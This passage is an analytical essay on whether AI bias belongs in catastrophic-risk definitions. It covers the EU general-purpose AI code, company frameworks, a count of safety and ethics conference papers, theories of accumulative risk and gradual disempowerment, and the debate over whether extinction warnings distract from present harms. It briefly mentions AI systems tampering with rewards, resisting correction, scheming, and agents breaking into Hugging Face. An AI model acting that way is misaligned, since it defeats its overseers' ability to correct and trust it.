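Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, blame pressure from companies. Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT's European office, and Caroli helped write the Act as a parliamentary staff member. They report that at a workshop on the third draft, one participant spoke of reducing requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. This may well have been a common view, but one remark from an unnamed person can't show that it determined the outcome.

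The drafters' legal reasoning is easier to trace. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and mentions significant effects on health, safety, fundamental rights and society. When the chairs presented the final text, they asked the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The Act's lead negotiators had argued in an open letter that wide adoption of a model could alone create a systemic risk. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out that the Act's explanatory preamble also mentions harmful bias.

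The drafters' reading fits the definition better, because the phrase about capabilities applies to everything that follows it. The negotiators presumably know better what they meant. But the drafters had included discrimination in the second draft while working from the same definition, so the wording allowed them to remove it but didn't require them to.

Companies' frameworks mostly leave out discrimination as well. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions among those covered by the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. NVIDIA, the chip maker, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. So companies can make rules about bias that require action. But a review may end in approval, so requiring one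 is weaker than OpenAI's rule that a model at its High threshold for biology must have safeguards before release.

### The arguments for leaving bias out

One argument for leaving bias out is that each instance of harm, such as a refused loan, is too small to count as a catastrophe. OpenAI's framework and California's law both require mass casualties or enormous financial damage, and California's law counts only harm from a single incident.

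CDT replies that a widely used model repeats its bias in every product that relies on it, so the harm has to be added up. Hospitals across the United States used the algorithm that rated Black patients as healthier than they were, and some of those patients may have become seriously ill because they didn't get extra care. Nobody would record those illnesses as one incident. CDT's point about total harm is convincing, but the law's catastrophe category requires a single incident, so harm that builds up slowly doesn't qualify, however large it grows.

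Existential-risk advocates put more weight on reversibility. Nobody can undo extinction, whereas a company can retrain a biased model and a court can compensate the people the model hurt. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro object that harms to Black people accumulate across health care, hiring and language technology. A patient who misses treatment may never recover, even if a court awards damages years later.

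Tegmark is right that extinction is different in kind, but the catastrophe category includes many other harms, some of them reversible. For example, a company can replace computers wrecked in a billion-dollar cyber-attack. Irreversibility could justify a very narrow category, but not one that includes expensive property damage and excludes discrimination. The European drafters also considered speed and reversibility in their second draft, and they still put discrimination on the list.

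The drafters said they removed bias because such risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". *EU's general purpose AI code*, a briefing by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, says that a developer can't know everything people will do with a general-purpose model, so the drafters wanted the businesses that build products on it to take responsibility. CDT examined the laws one by one.

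| Law | What it offers | CDT's objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules on AI systems | Duties for high-risk products, including management of risks to rights | Many products fall outside the high-risk group, and a business has to deal only with risks that it can reduce by designing its own product differently |
| General Data Protection Regulation | Protection of personal data | Regulators still decide case by case whether it applies to a model |
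| Digital Services Act | Risk assessments that cover fundamental rights | It binds only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | Rules for dominant "gatekeeper" companies | Not every developer is a gatekeeper, and the law contains no duties on fundamental rights |

The first objection is the most serious. The drafters were giving the responsibility to the people with the least information. If the bias is in the underlying model, a recruitment company that rents the model can't remove it, and under the third draft the developer did not have to tell the company what it had done to detect bias in the training data.

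As at Bletchley, the argument that existing law already covers bias would also exclude biological attacks and hacking from the category, since both are already crimes. A defender of the drafters could answer that punishment comes too late in an epidemic, while a court can remedy much discrimination afterwards. That difference is real, but it depends on victims finding out, and a job applicant whom a model has marked down usually sees only a rejection.

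The last argument is that nobody has a suitable test for bias. Testers can ask a model about viruses and judge whether its answers would help a novice. There is no similar threshold at which a model becomes discriminatory, because the same model may treat people fairly when translating their letters and unfairly when ranking their applications. AI ethics scholars reply that they have been measuring bias for years. A company could easily set a limit on gaps in error rates like those *Gender Shades* found. Silva and Oduro complain that most frameworks set no such limit, even for models that systematically disadvantage Black people in housing, employment or criminal justice.

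The drafters kept loss of control on the compulsory list even though there was no accepted test for it. In comments on the third draft, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* called the risk closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, and said that a developer had no scientifically established way to prove it had been careful. The first objection looks much less convincing now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, but the second was fair in 2025.

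Even with error rates, a company setting a threshold has to decide how much racial discrimination it would accept, and perhaps nobody wants to publish that number. The final code partly avoids this problem by letting companies use other criteria where tiers of risk are unsuitable, but only for risks outside the compulsory four. The lack of a threshold is therefore a reason to treat bias differently from biological weapons, but a poor reason to ignore it.

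### A count of who appears in safety research

Silva and Oduro think these arguments miss the point because the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake" and has little to do with severity. They take this from Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the well-off white man, as if he were humanity in general. Researchers who promise to save humanity might then be thinking mostly of him. Silva and Oduro used this idea to make predictions about published research and specified what would count against it, such as finding that papers on race had spread through the mainstream conferences as safety papers did.

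They sorted the 69,290 conference papers in two stages. First, a language model read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. When unsure, it was to choose safety or ethics, since the second stage could remove papers included by mistake. This left 3,172 candidates for safety and 5,202 for ethics. Then a related model, with much longer instructions, removed papers that raised the concern only in passing. It also recorded each remaining paper's methods, whether the abstract mentioned harm to people, and how it dealt with race. The final counts were 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

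To check the labels, Silva and Oduro gave samples to a model from a different company. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper at the first stage 98% of the time, and on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people 85% of the time. They almost never disagreed about whether an abstract named Black communities. The labels were least reliable on which papers raised the concern only in passing. The models agreed 85% of the time here too, but most papers passed this test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46.

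An author then settled 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the study's labels in 96 of them. On the questions about race, the author sided with the labels in 30 of 35. At the first stage, though, the author preferred the second model's answer in 18 of 30 cases. An author also knows what the study is expected to find, so an outsider would have been a better judge.

Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). That year they overtook ethics papers, which numbered 1,213.

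| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Carry out audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. None named Black or African-diaspora communities.

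### How much of the result comes from the definitions

The first row of the table is less striking than it looks. Silva and Oduro defined ethics papers as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, so most were bound to mention such harms. They also told the model not to count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so a paper on preventing AI from causing human extinction could be recorded as mentioning no such harm.

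The figures on race have a similar problem. The instructions classed work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this makes part of their result true by construction. They offer three more measures that supposedly don't depend on the classes.

The first is how often safety papers mention race. This depends on how the papers were classified, because many of those most likely to mention race had already been placed outside safety under the instructions. The measure still has some value, since papers that test models for harmful output could stay in safety. None of the 91 papers on harm and trustworthiness evaluations gave race a substantial role, even though the topic's definition includes biased and unfair outputs.

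The second measure, vocabulary, works better. Silva and Oduro examined the words used for the harm in the abstracts of all 254 papers that focused on race, whichever class they were in. Only three used the language of safety, either alone or with the language of ethics. This is good evidence that researchers don't describe racial harm as a safety problem, but it doesn't show whether safety researchers rejected the subject or the people who study race preferred other words.

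The third is where the papers appeared. The three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all papers but 55% of those focused on race, while the four machine learning conferences published 76.5% of all papers but only 12% of those on race. Silva and Oduro conclude that research on racial harm did not enter the mainstream as safety research did. But they also count the language-processing conferences as mainstream, and these published a third of the papers on race (85 of 254) and only about a fifth of all papers. Research on race was therefore underrepresented mainly at the machine learning conferences.

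They also read only titles and abstracts, so they miss papers that mention tests for racial bias only in the main text. They leave out journals, workshops and company reports, and this omission matters more for safety than for ethics.

Strangely, few of the safety papers focused on catastrophe. Only 28, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Silva and Oduro rightly treat this as a further embarrassment for a field justified by the risk of catastrophe, but it also weakens their inference. Biological weapons are firmly in the catastrophe category even though conference papers hardly deal with them, so the absence of race from the same papers can't explain why bias was left out.

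### Does the line follow the victim?

Silva and Oduro are right that severity alone doesn't determine which harms count as catastrophic, as the single-incident condition shows. Their claim that it depends on who the victims are is harder to support, because they didn't measure severity or compare similar harms with different victims. Other exclusions suggest that it depends on how the harm happens. Mass surveillance and fraud also fit badly in the category, though they can affect people of any race. Like discrimination, they build up case by case and depend heavily on how somebody uses the model.

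The best evidence for Silva and Oduro's view is a handful of papers about the safety field's own tools. Researchers found that methods for removing toxic language, hate speech filters and some alignment training harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The fault is in the model or the filter, and a developer can test for it. If safety researchers cared only about the form of a harm, they ought to have been interested. It is odd, then, that the papers described the problem as one of ethics, though the researchers may simply have used the words their colleagues use.

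A weaker claim seems more likely to be true, which is that the definition is neutral in its wording but still works against particular people. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination. A definition that requires one sudden event leaves out harms that accumulate over years, and if AI ethics scholars are right, those harms fall most heavily on people who were already disadvantaged. This could happen even if nobody who wrote the definition intended it or thought about race at all.

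### Scholars who did not want bias under safety

CDT wanted discrimination on the compulsory list because companies would then have had to act on it. Some people who worry about bias don't want it there. Silva and Oduro warn that readers could take their study as a case for absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms".

The worry is reasonable because domain expansion would give authority over discrimination to safety researchers, who nearly always work with automated metrics and almost never study the people a system affects. They might reduce discrimination to a benchmark score. A developer could then pass the test and announce that its model was safe, while a hospital or a police force went on using it unfairly. Hugging Face has similarly complained about testing models without regard to context. Silva and Oduro don't want to leave things as they are either, because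 they think AI ethics tends to treat real injuries as philosophical puzzles. Some scholars would rather redefine safety before including bias in it.

This makes the missing papers hard to interpret. Christensen's criticism of sociologists suggests that people may be absent from an institution because they never wanted to join. There is less doubt in Europe, where rights groups asked in writing for a compulsory duty and were refused.

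### Three signs for bias

There is only slight evidence that bias has been included in the catastrophe category. The final European code lists it as an example and as a source of risk, and NVIDIA and Cohere include it in their frameworks. The Californian and New York definitions of catastrophic risk leave it out. Britain's AI Security Institute has said it will not focus on bias, and the *International AI Safety Report* had a section on bias in 2025 but not in 2026.

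The duties are even more limited. A company that signs the European code must consider discrimination, but it mostly decides for itself whether it must do anything more. NVIDIA has committed to a review.

Hardly any research on bias belongs to the study of catastrophic risk, but there is plenty of it elsewhere. Silva and Oduro counted 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination at the same ten conferences, about four for every five safety papers of any kind, and classed them all as ethics.

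## Attempts to widen the meaning of safety and existential risk

People who want governments and companies to treat bias as seriously as biological weapons can also try to redefine "safety" and "existential risk." Some want "AI safety" to cover every harm from AI, so that a biased hospital algorithm would be a safety problem even if it never caused a catastrophe. Others want "existential" to cover ruin that comes slowly or happens to one person or country.

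People can widen "safety" simply by agreeing to use the word differently, but the claim that present harms could slowly destroy civilisation is a prediction that may be wrong, so it needs evidence.

### A definition of safety that covers every harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception. It covers bias, misinformation, loss of privacy and the use of artists' work without consent, as well as terrorism and systems that escape human control.

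Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many safety researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but would not follow it in practice. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, begins with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then says that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. They find two narrower meanings in use. Under the first, the Catastrophic Conception, the field is about catastrophic harms from future systems. Under the second, the Engineering Conception, it consists of work that applies the methods of safety engineering, such as listing the ways a system could fail and estimating how likely each one is.

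They choose between these definitions by asking which would be most useful. A good definition should explain what existing safety research has in common and help to reduce harm.

The Catastrophic Conception explains the field poorly. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and the same methods often apply to small harms and large ones. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data. Silva and Oduro's count also supports this point, since very few of the safety papers they found were mainly about catastrophic dangers.

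Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare the definitions' effects on harm by imagining a research community organised around each one. In the Safe Scenario, researchers prioritise the projects they expect to prevent the most harm, and politicians consult whoever knows how to prevent it. In the Catastrophic Scenario, only catastrophes from future systems count. Useful projects on present harms automatically lose out, as do the experts who work on them, some of whom might have had good ideas about catastrophes. Researchers who experiment on current models also have to argue that their results will hold for future ones. The people most likely to make that argument already accept the catastrophic view, so the definition tends to exclude everyone else.

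The comparison is less informative than it looks, because a community that always picks the projects that prevent the most harm will necessarily prevent more harm than one that doesn't. Real communities have to estimate how much harm each project would prevent, and the two groups disagree about those estimates. With eight billion people alive, a project that reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 lives, not counting future generations. An existential-risk advocate who believed the one-in-a-million estimate could accept the Safety Conception and still fund very little besides such projects, while an AI ethics scholar who thought the estimate was made up would fund audits instead.

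Harding and Kirk-Giannini partly recognise this. Some worry that catastrophes would get less attention, and they reply that research on catastrophes would have to win attention on its merits, which they suspect it wouldn't. Their practical recommendations would change more than the definition itself. They want both kinds of research to appear at the same conferences, companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and safety funders to consider projects that don't mention catastrophe. AI ethics scholars would then share the money and access that help a group own a problem.

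### What 383 safety papers were about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) make a similar case by reviewing published research. They worry that tying safety to extinction excludes people who care about safety for other reasons and misleads the public about the field. It could also turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". This gave them 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. After reading the papers, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk.

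In the papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed, the most common type of risk was noise and outliers, where a system fails when its data are corrupted or unusual. Other types included deliberate attacks on a system's inputs, poor monitoring, and learning systems that try something dangerous while exploring. The least common was undesirable behaviour, such as a system tampering with its own reward or resisting correction. This category included the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is best understood as a continuation of the work that made aircraft and medicines safer.

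The search terms probably explain some of this result. In machine learning, "robust" often describes a method that still works when the data are noisy, so a search for the word was bound to find many papers about noise. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their search ended in November 2023 and left out web forums and most preprints. Existential-risk advocates do much of their writing there. The review is good evidence that plenty of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but weak evidence about what the people who call themselves the AI safety community care about most.

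It also broadens the field mainly towards engineering. None of the eight types is discrimination, though privacy violations appear under two of them. A scholar who studies unfair lending might find this version of AI safety less familiar than an aircraft safety engineer would.

### One word for different tests

Wang, who calls safety a boundary object, compares two American documents that define it very differently. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) covers systems in normal use and recommends independent audits and protection from harms such as discrimination. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, covered incidents that cause mass casualties or great financial damage, partly because of malicious users.

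A model could pass a test for bias and fail a test for help with weapons, or the reverse. A recruitment program that rejects qualified women may be useless to anyone trying to build a weapon, while a chatbot that treats its users fairly may still explain how to make nerve gas. Wang thinks it is healthy for people to keep arguing about the definition. Continuing disagreement is harder to accept in a testing institute than in a public debate, because somebody at the institute has to decide which test to run.

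### Keeping extinction apart from image generators

In early 2024, Google's Gemini model produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black. Albergotti (2024) reports in the Semafor article *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that some people in the industry feared such incidents would hurt the whole AI safety movement. One attendee at a meeting of a White House advisory committee worried that conservatives would come to see "AI safety" as another name for "woke AI". Mike Solana, an investor and newsletter writer, found it absurd to use the same term for both protecting civilisation and deciding how many women in headscarves appear in pictures of car mechanics.

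Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks to make fair loans are different projects that need different names. His example is fairer than Solana's, because a refused loan can do real damage. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also advised people to be precise and, if they are worried about deepfakes, to talk about deepfakes.

Albergotti agrees with them and draws a comparison with the American agency that protects workers from physical injury. Nobody expects it to prevent discrimination, retrain people who have lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions as well. This is a good argument against giving one agency every problem, but it is less persuasive about research, where the same training data can cause both hate speech and bomb instructions. Dividing the work also helps only if every problem goes to an agency that can deal with it.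 When Britain's institute dropped bias, the programmes that remained had no power to test a leading company's model before release.

Some evidence suggests that a broad definition of safety is politically risky. President Biden's executive order put civil rights and biosecurity under the heading of safety, and when President Trump revoked it, the reporting rules for the largest models ended as well. But Trump might also have revoked a narrower order, since he objected to regulating AI in general. SB 1047 defined safety narrowly and still failed in California, a state run by Democrats.

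### How existential-risk advocates lost control of "safety"

Yudkowsky also said that most people working on AI bias had been very scornful of extinction risk. He guessed that they were broadening the meaning of every term for efforts to prevent extinction in order to end those efforts.

*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* is an essay by a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute who has long worried about extinction. It says that existential-risk advocates adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 and broadened their subject to include problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. They wanted to make the subject respectable and, according to the essay, partly succeeded.

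But as AI safety became respectable, it attracted researchers who had no particular interest in extinction. Yarin Gal, who also directed research at the British institute, was content to be known for safety work but did not call it "existential safety". Advocates had once found the dilution of "safety" useful, but had since popularised the longer name to counter it. Others began to use "AI alignment" for the problem of keeping a superintelligent system from pursuing the wrong goals.

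Domain expansion usually gives a problem's owners more to control, but here it weakened their control. The advocates needed other people to accept the wider definition, and those people could then call themselves safety experts with as much right as the advocates. An engineer who makes cars more reliable can advise a legislator on AI safety without believing that AI could kill everyone. The legislator may well prefer that advice because it is less alarming and easier to act on.

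Widening the meaning of "safety" also attracted new opponents. Companies' early safety work on language models paid a lot of attention to racial and gender bias. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* argues that this made it easier for the Trump administration and technology interests to associate all AI safety with "wokeness", and so to dismiss worries about unemployment and extinction. Some people then renamed their work "AI security". A new name can help people avoid old opponents, but they have to explain the problem again, and powerful groups in intelligence and defence already claimed "security" as their field.

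Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on the AI Bill of Rights, disputes that the word "safety" ever belonged to the advocates. She told Albergotti that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had worked on safe algorithms first, using a broad definition that Britain's institute later tried to narrow. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want a broad definition, but they think the phrase "AI safety" has referred to catastrophic risk since it was first used. Both histories can be true, because people were making algorithms safer before anyone called that work "AI safety". But whoever came first has a better claim to define the field, so each side has a reason to prefer its own version.

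### AI ethics scholars who refuse the name

Yudkowsky's suspicion is also hard to reconcile with the many AI ethics scholars who don't want to join the safety field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that some researchers question whether the AI safety community contributes anything of its own. They cite Emily Bender, a co-author of the Stochastic Parrots paper, whose essay calls talk of a "schism" ahistorical. The word implies that the two fields were once one. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Timnit Gebru asked at a conference in June 2023 how seriously people should take worries about existential risk. Researchers who doubt the danger have an obvious reason not to work under a name that audiences associate with it.

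Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out, though not as an objection, that even their broad definition of safety leaves out research on power, legitimacy and justice, because these are not mainly questions about reducing harm. Suppose a government lets a company's software decide who receives disability benefits, and the software makes very few mistakes. A safety researcher would try to reduce them further, while an AI ethics scholar might ask what gives the company the right to decide and how a claimant can challenge the decision. Safety researchers also tend to assume that people agree on what counts as harm and can measure it, which some fairness researchers question. A scholar who accepted the safety label could win funding for the measurable part of the work and find the rest ignored.

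### Existential for whom?

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London (official transcript in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023) reports that she mentioned huge cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons, which are often called existential threats because they could endanger humanity's existence.

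Harris then asked about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs: "is that not existential for her?" She also mentioned older people who lose healthcare because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether a flood of disinformation was "existential for democracy", according to RNZ (2023). Becker's Payer Issues' *Kamala Harris spotlights AI's potential harm in health insurance* quotes her as saying that such threats "also feel existential" to many people.

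This was frame extension, since Harris applied the language of extinction to other problems without suggesting that a denied insurance claim could help wipe out humanity. Researchers normally define an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The answer to her question about the woman is no by that definition. If a disaster for one person were enough, cancer and car crashes would also be existential risks.

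But the ordinary use was already loose. Neither of her conventional examples was about a machine out of control, and even a very large cyberattack would be unlikely to kill everyone. Wang takes her to be asking "safety for whom?" People who speak of a risk to humanity don't have to say which people they mean. A government that promises to keep AI safe can expect the woman in the example to ask whether it will be safe for her.

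### How small harms might add up to collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, keeps the usual definition of an existential catastrophe but argues that one could happen in an unfamiliar way. She calls the familiar story, in which a superintelligent system suddenly overpowers humanity, the decisive hypothesis. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, which has five steps:

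1. Many ordinary AI systems cause limited harm. They spread deepfakes, help criminals break into household devices and put people out of work.
2. The effects spread to connected parts of the economy, politics and the armed forces.
3. They make one another worse. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance.
4. Society gradually loses its ability to recover from shocks.
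5. A shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. After years of deepfakes and propaganda, they don't trust one another enough to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

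If Kasirzadeh is right, AI ethics scholars have been studying the early stages of an existential catastrophe all along. Her argument is an example of domain expansion because it would make manipulation and surveillance part of existential risk and give the people who study them authority over that risk. She recommends a network of bodies that watch for harms building up across sectors, as financial regulators do, together with central controls on the most advanced AI.

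### Whether present harms can do this, or only might

One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more closely connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread, but most economies recovered, so it gives little support to the fifth step.

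She also compares AI's harms to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. Emissions add up because they all enter the same atmosphere, where scientists can measure them. Nobody has found anything similar that connects a deepfake with a biased loan decision. Some harms may reinforce one another, while others fade or provoke a successful reform.

The cyberattack in her scenario shuts down power grids on three continents, which would be a disaster in any society and already counts as a catastrophe. To find out how much the earlier harms contributed, a researcher would have to compare the attack's effects with those of the same attack on a society without them. Kasirzadeh proposed computer simulations, which could make that comparison, but had not run any. She also left it to future research to find the thresholds at which harms become dangerous and to calculate how harms combine.

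Her argument therefore makes it plausible that present harms could add up to collapse, but doesn't establish it. She claims only that there is no inherent reason to think her hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That standard is reasonable, since the paperclip machine is also a thought experiment, but two untested hypotheses aren't necessarily equally likely.

The argument also would not cover every harm. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and her scenario would work almost as well without its discriminatory profiling. Under this argument, a harm matters because it contributes to collapse. A society can treat a minority terribly and remain stable for generations, so the harms that AI ethics scholars care about most might be given little weight.

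In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that stories of gradual catastrophe include only feedback that makes matters worse, as if people would do nothing while their society fell apart. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. AI's effects may also differ from place to place, because the European Union and China have institutions very different from America's.

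Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who includes citizens' resistance in her surveillance example and says in a note that corrective feedback may delay a crisis. Resistance also doesn't always make a society more stable. Jedlička himself thinks AI could lead to serious conflict between people whose living depends on it and people it has displaced. But he is right that a model needs stabilizing forces as well as destabilizing ones, because a model in which every effect reinforces the others will predict collapse whatever the real danger.

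### A slow catastrophe from the existential-risk side

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another slow route to catastrophe, but it starts from the concerns of existential-risk advocates. Its coauthor David Krueger had written with Andrew Critch in 2020 about the ways AI could cause extinction.

They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and shop, but also because these institutions depend on human work. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of American national income, and workers spend it on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers, who can refuse to shoot. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and replaces the soldiers, rulers and companies will have less reason to care what people want. Any company or country that keeps people in charge may lose out to rivals that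 don't.

Attempts to fix one part of the problem can make another worse. For example, if a government taxed AI profits to give everyone an income, people would depend completely on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually be unable to influence anything important, or even to feed themselves, even if no AI ever plotted against them.

| | Decisive hypothesis | Accumulative hypothesis | Gradual disempowerment |
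|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | One superintelligent system with the wrong goals | Harm from many ordinary systems | AI that does most jobs better or more cheaply than people |
| How it ends | Sudden extinction or permanent ruin | A shock destroys a weakened society | Institutions keep running but stop serving people, who may die out |
| Role of present harms such as bias | None | They weaken society beforehand | Small |

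Kulveit and colleagues explain better than Kasirzadeh why society might fail to correct itself, because in their account people lose the bargaining power to do so. But like Kasirzadeh, they describe what could happen, and their evidence is mostly analogy, such as the observation that governments living on oil revenue often answer less to their citizens. Norway is still a democracy after decades of large oil revenues, though it was one before it found the oil. Voters who see their influence shrinking might also use their remaining votes to stop it.

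The two expansions also affect ownership differently. Kasirzadeh gives authority to people who study deepfakes, surveillance and discrimination. Kulveit and colleagues keep the outcome that existential-risk advocates already feared, a permanent loss of human control, and add another way to reach it. They call for help from economists, political scientists and sociologists, but the problem remains recognisably the advocates' own. Their argument also had precedents. Nick Bostrom listed a slow erosion of human values among existential risks in 2002, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in 2019.

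Researchers have begun to treat such slow routes as catastrophic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes gradual loss of control and defines it in almost the same way as Kasirzadeh, as small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event. Yet its worked example, in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford to live, comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Dimensional Characterization* concludes that much of the remedy would lie in how society uses AI and looks after people, which a company can't test for before releasing a model. Such a catastrophe would also be hard to fit under California's single-incident rule.

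Kasirzadeh introduced the accumulative hypothesis to explain how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but "accumulative" has since acquired a wider meaning. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative AI risk" for what may happen to someone who talks to a chatbot every day. Each reply might be sympathetic and within the rules, while the conversations as a whole slowly change how the person thinks. The paper says such risks call for sustained attention, "just as existential AI risks do", and so treats the two as different.

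## Whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harms

Critics of existential-risk advocates often say that warnings of extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing. Most of the dispute depends on forecasts or values, but this claim is about cause and effect in the present, so researchers can test it without knowing what AI will eventually do. People on both sides were confident of the answer long before anyone had collected much evidence.

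### What the warnings might use up

The distraction argument has three premises:

1. Something that work on AI's dangers needs, such as money or lawmakers' time, is limited.
2. Warnings of extinction win more of it for the danger of extinction.
3. That extra share comes out of work on AI's present harms.

If all three are true, present harms get less than they would have without the warnings.

Few people dispute the first premise, since newspapers and legislatures have limited room for problems. The third is much less certain. An editor who makes space for an article about rogue AI may drop one about biased hiring software, but could just as well drop one about football. The article might also interest the editor in AI and lead to more coverage of hiring software.

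Even if warnings of catastrophe do draw attention from present harms, that doesn't show that anyone has done wrong. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would accept some neglect of other problems to prevent it, while someone who thinks the chance is negligible would resent even one hearing spent on it.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine *Noema*, makes the strongest version of the argument. It responded to the extinction statement of May 2023. Three of the writers worked at universities in Montreal and the fourth was a vice president at Google. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can't study every danger, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what to worry about, so public attention tends to settle on a few subjects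 at a time. Richards and colleagues would let research on extinction continue but object to making it a global priority, which they think would take attention and money from problems such as biased decisions, privacy and the effects of AI on workers.

Richards and colleagues add that attention to present harms doesn't weaken efforts against extinction, but that warnings of extinction do draw attention from present harms. One reason is that if people rank dangers by multiplying how bad an outcome is by how likely it is, and treat extinction as infinitely bad, extinction comes first however unlikely it is. Another is that rules written for a future superintelligence may get in the way of rules for today's systems. For example, a limit on publishing AI models might help keep a dangerous system off the internet, but it could also make companies less open and protect monopolies. Richards and colleagues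 also think that work on present problems, such as manipulation by chatbots, would help prevent extinction.

Scarcity alone can't produce this asymmetry, since an hour spent on hiring software is also an hour not spent on runaway AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* claims the reverse. In the commenter's view, halting AI development would also protect people from racist systems and mass unemployment, while clever fixes for those problems draw money and talent away from preventing extinction. Each side thinks its own remedy would also solve the other's problem, so whether someone sees the asymmetry as real depends on what they already believe about the danger.

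Other critics worry about different scarce resources. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, are concerned mostly with media coverage. They argue that extinction makes such a good story that people give it too much weight and overlook immediate threats, as well as other dangers to humanity, such as drug-resistant infections. In 2023 the editors of *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords was concerned about policymakers' time, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, complained that the warnings redirect money and legislators' attention.

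These are separate predictions. The public could go on worrying about bias while foundations stopped paying anyone to study it.

### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the prediction about public concern. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

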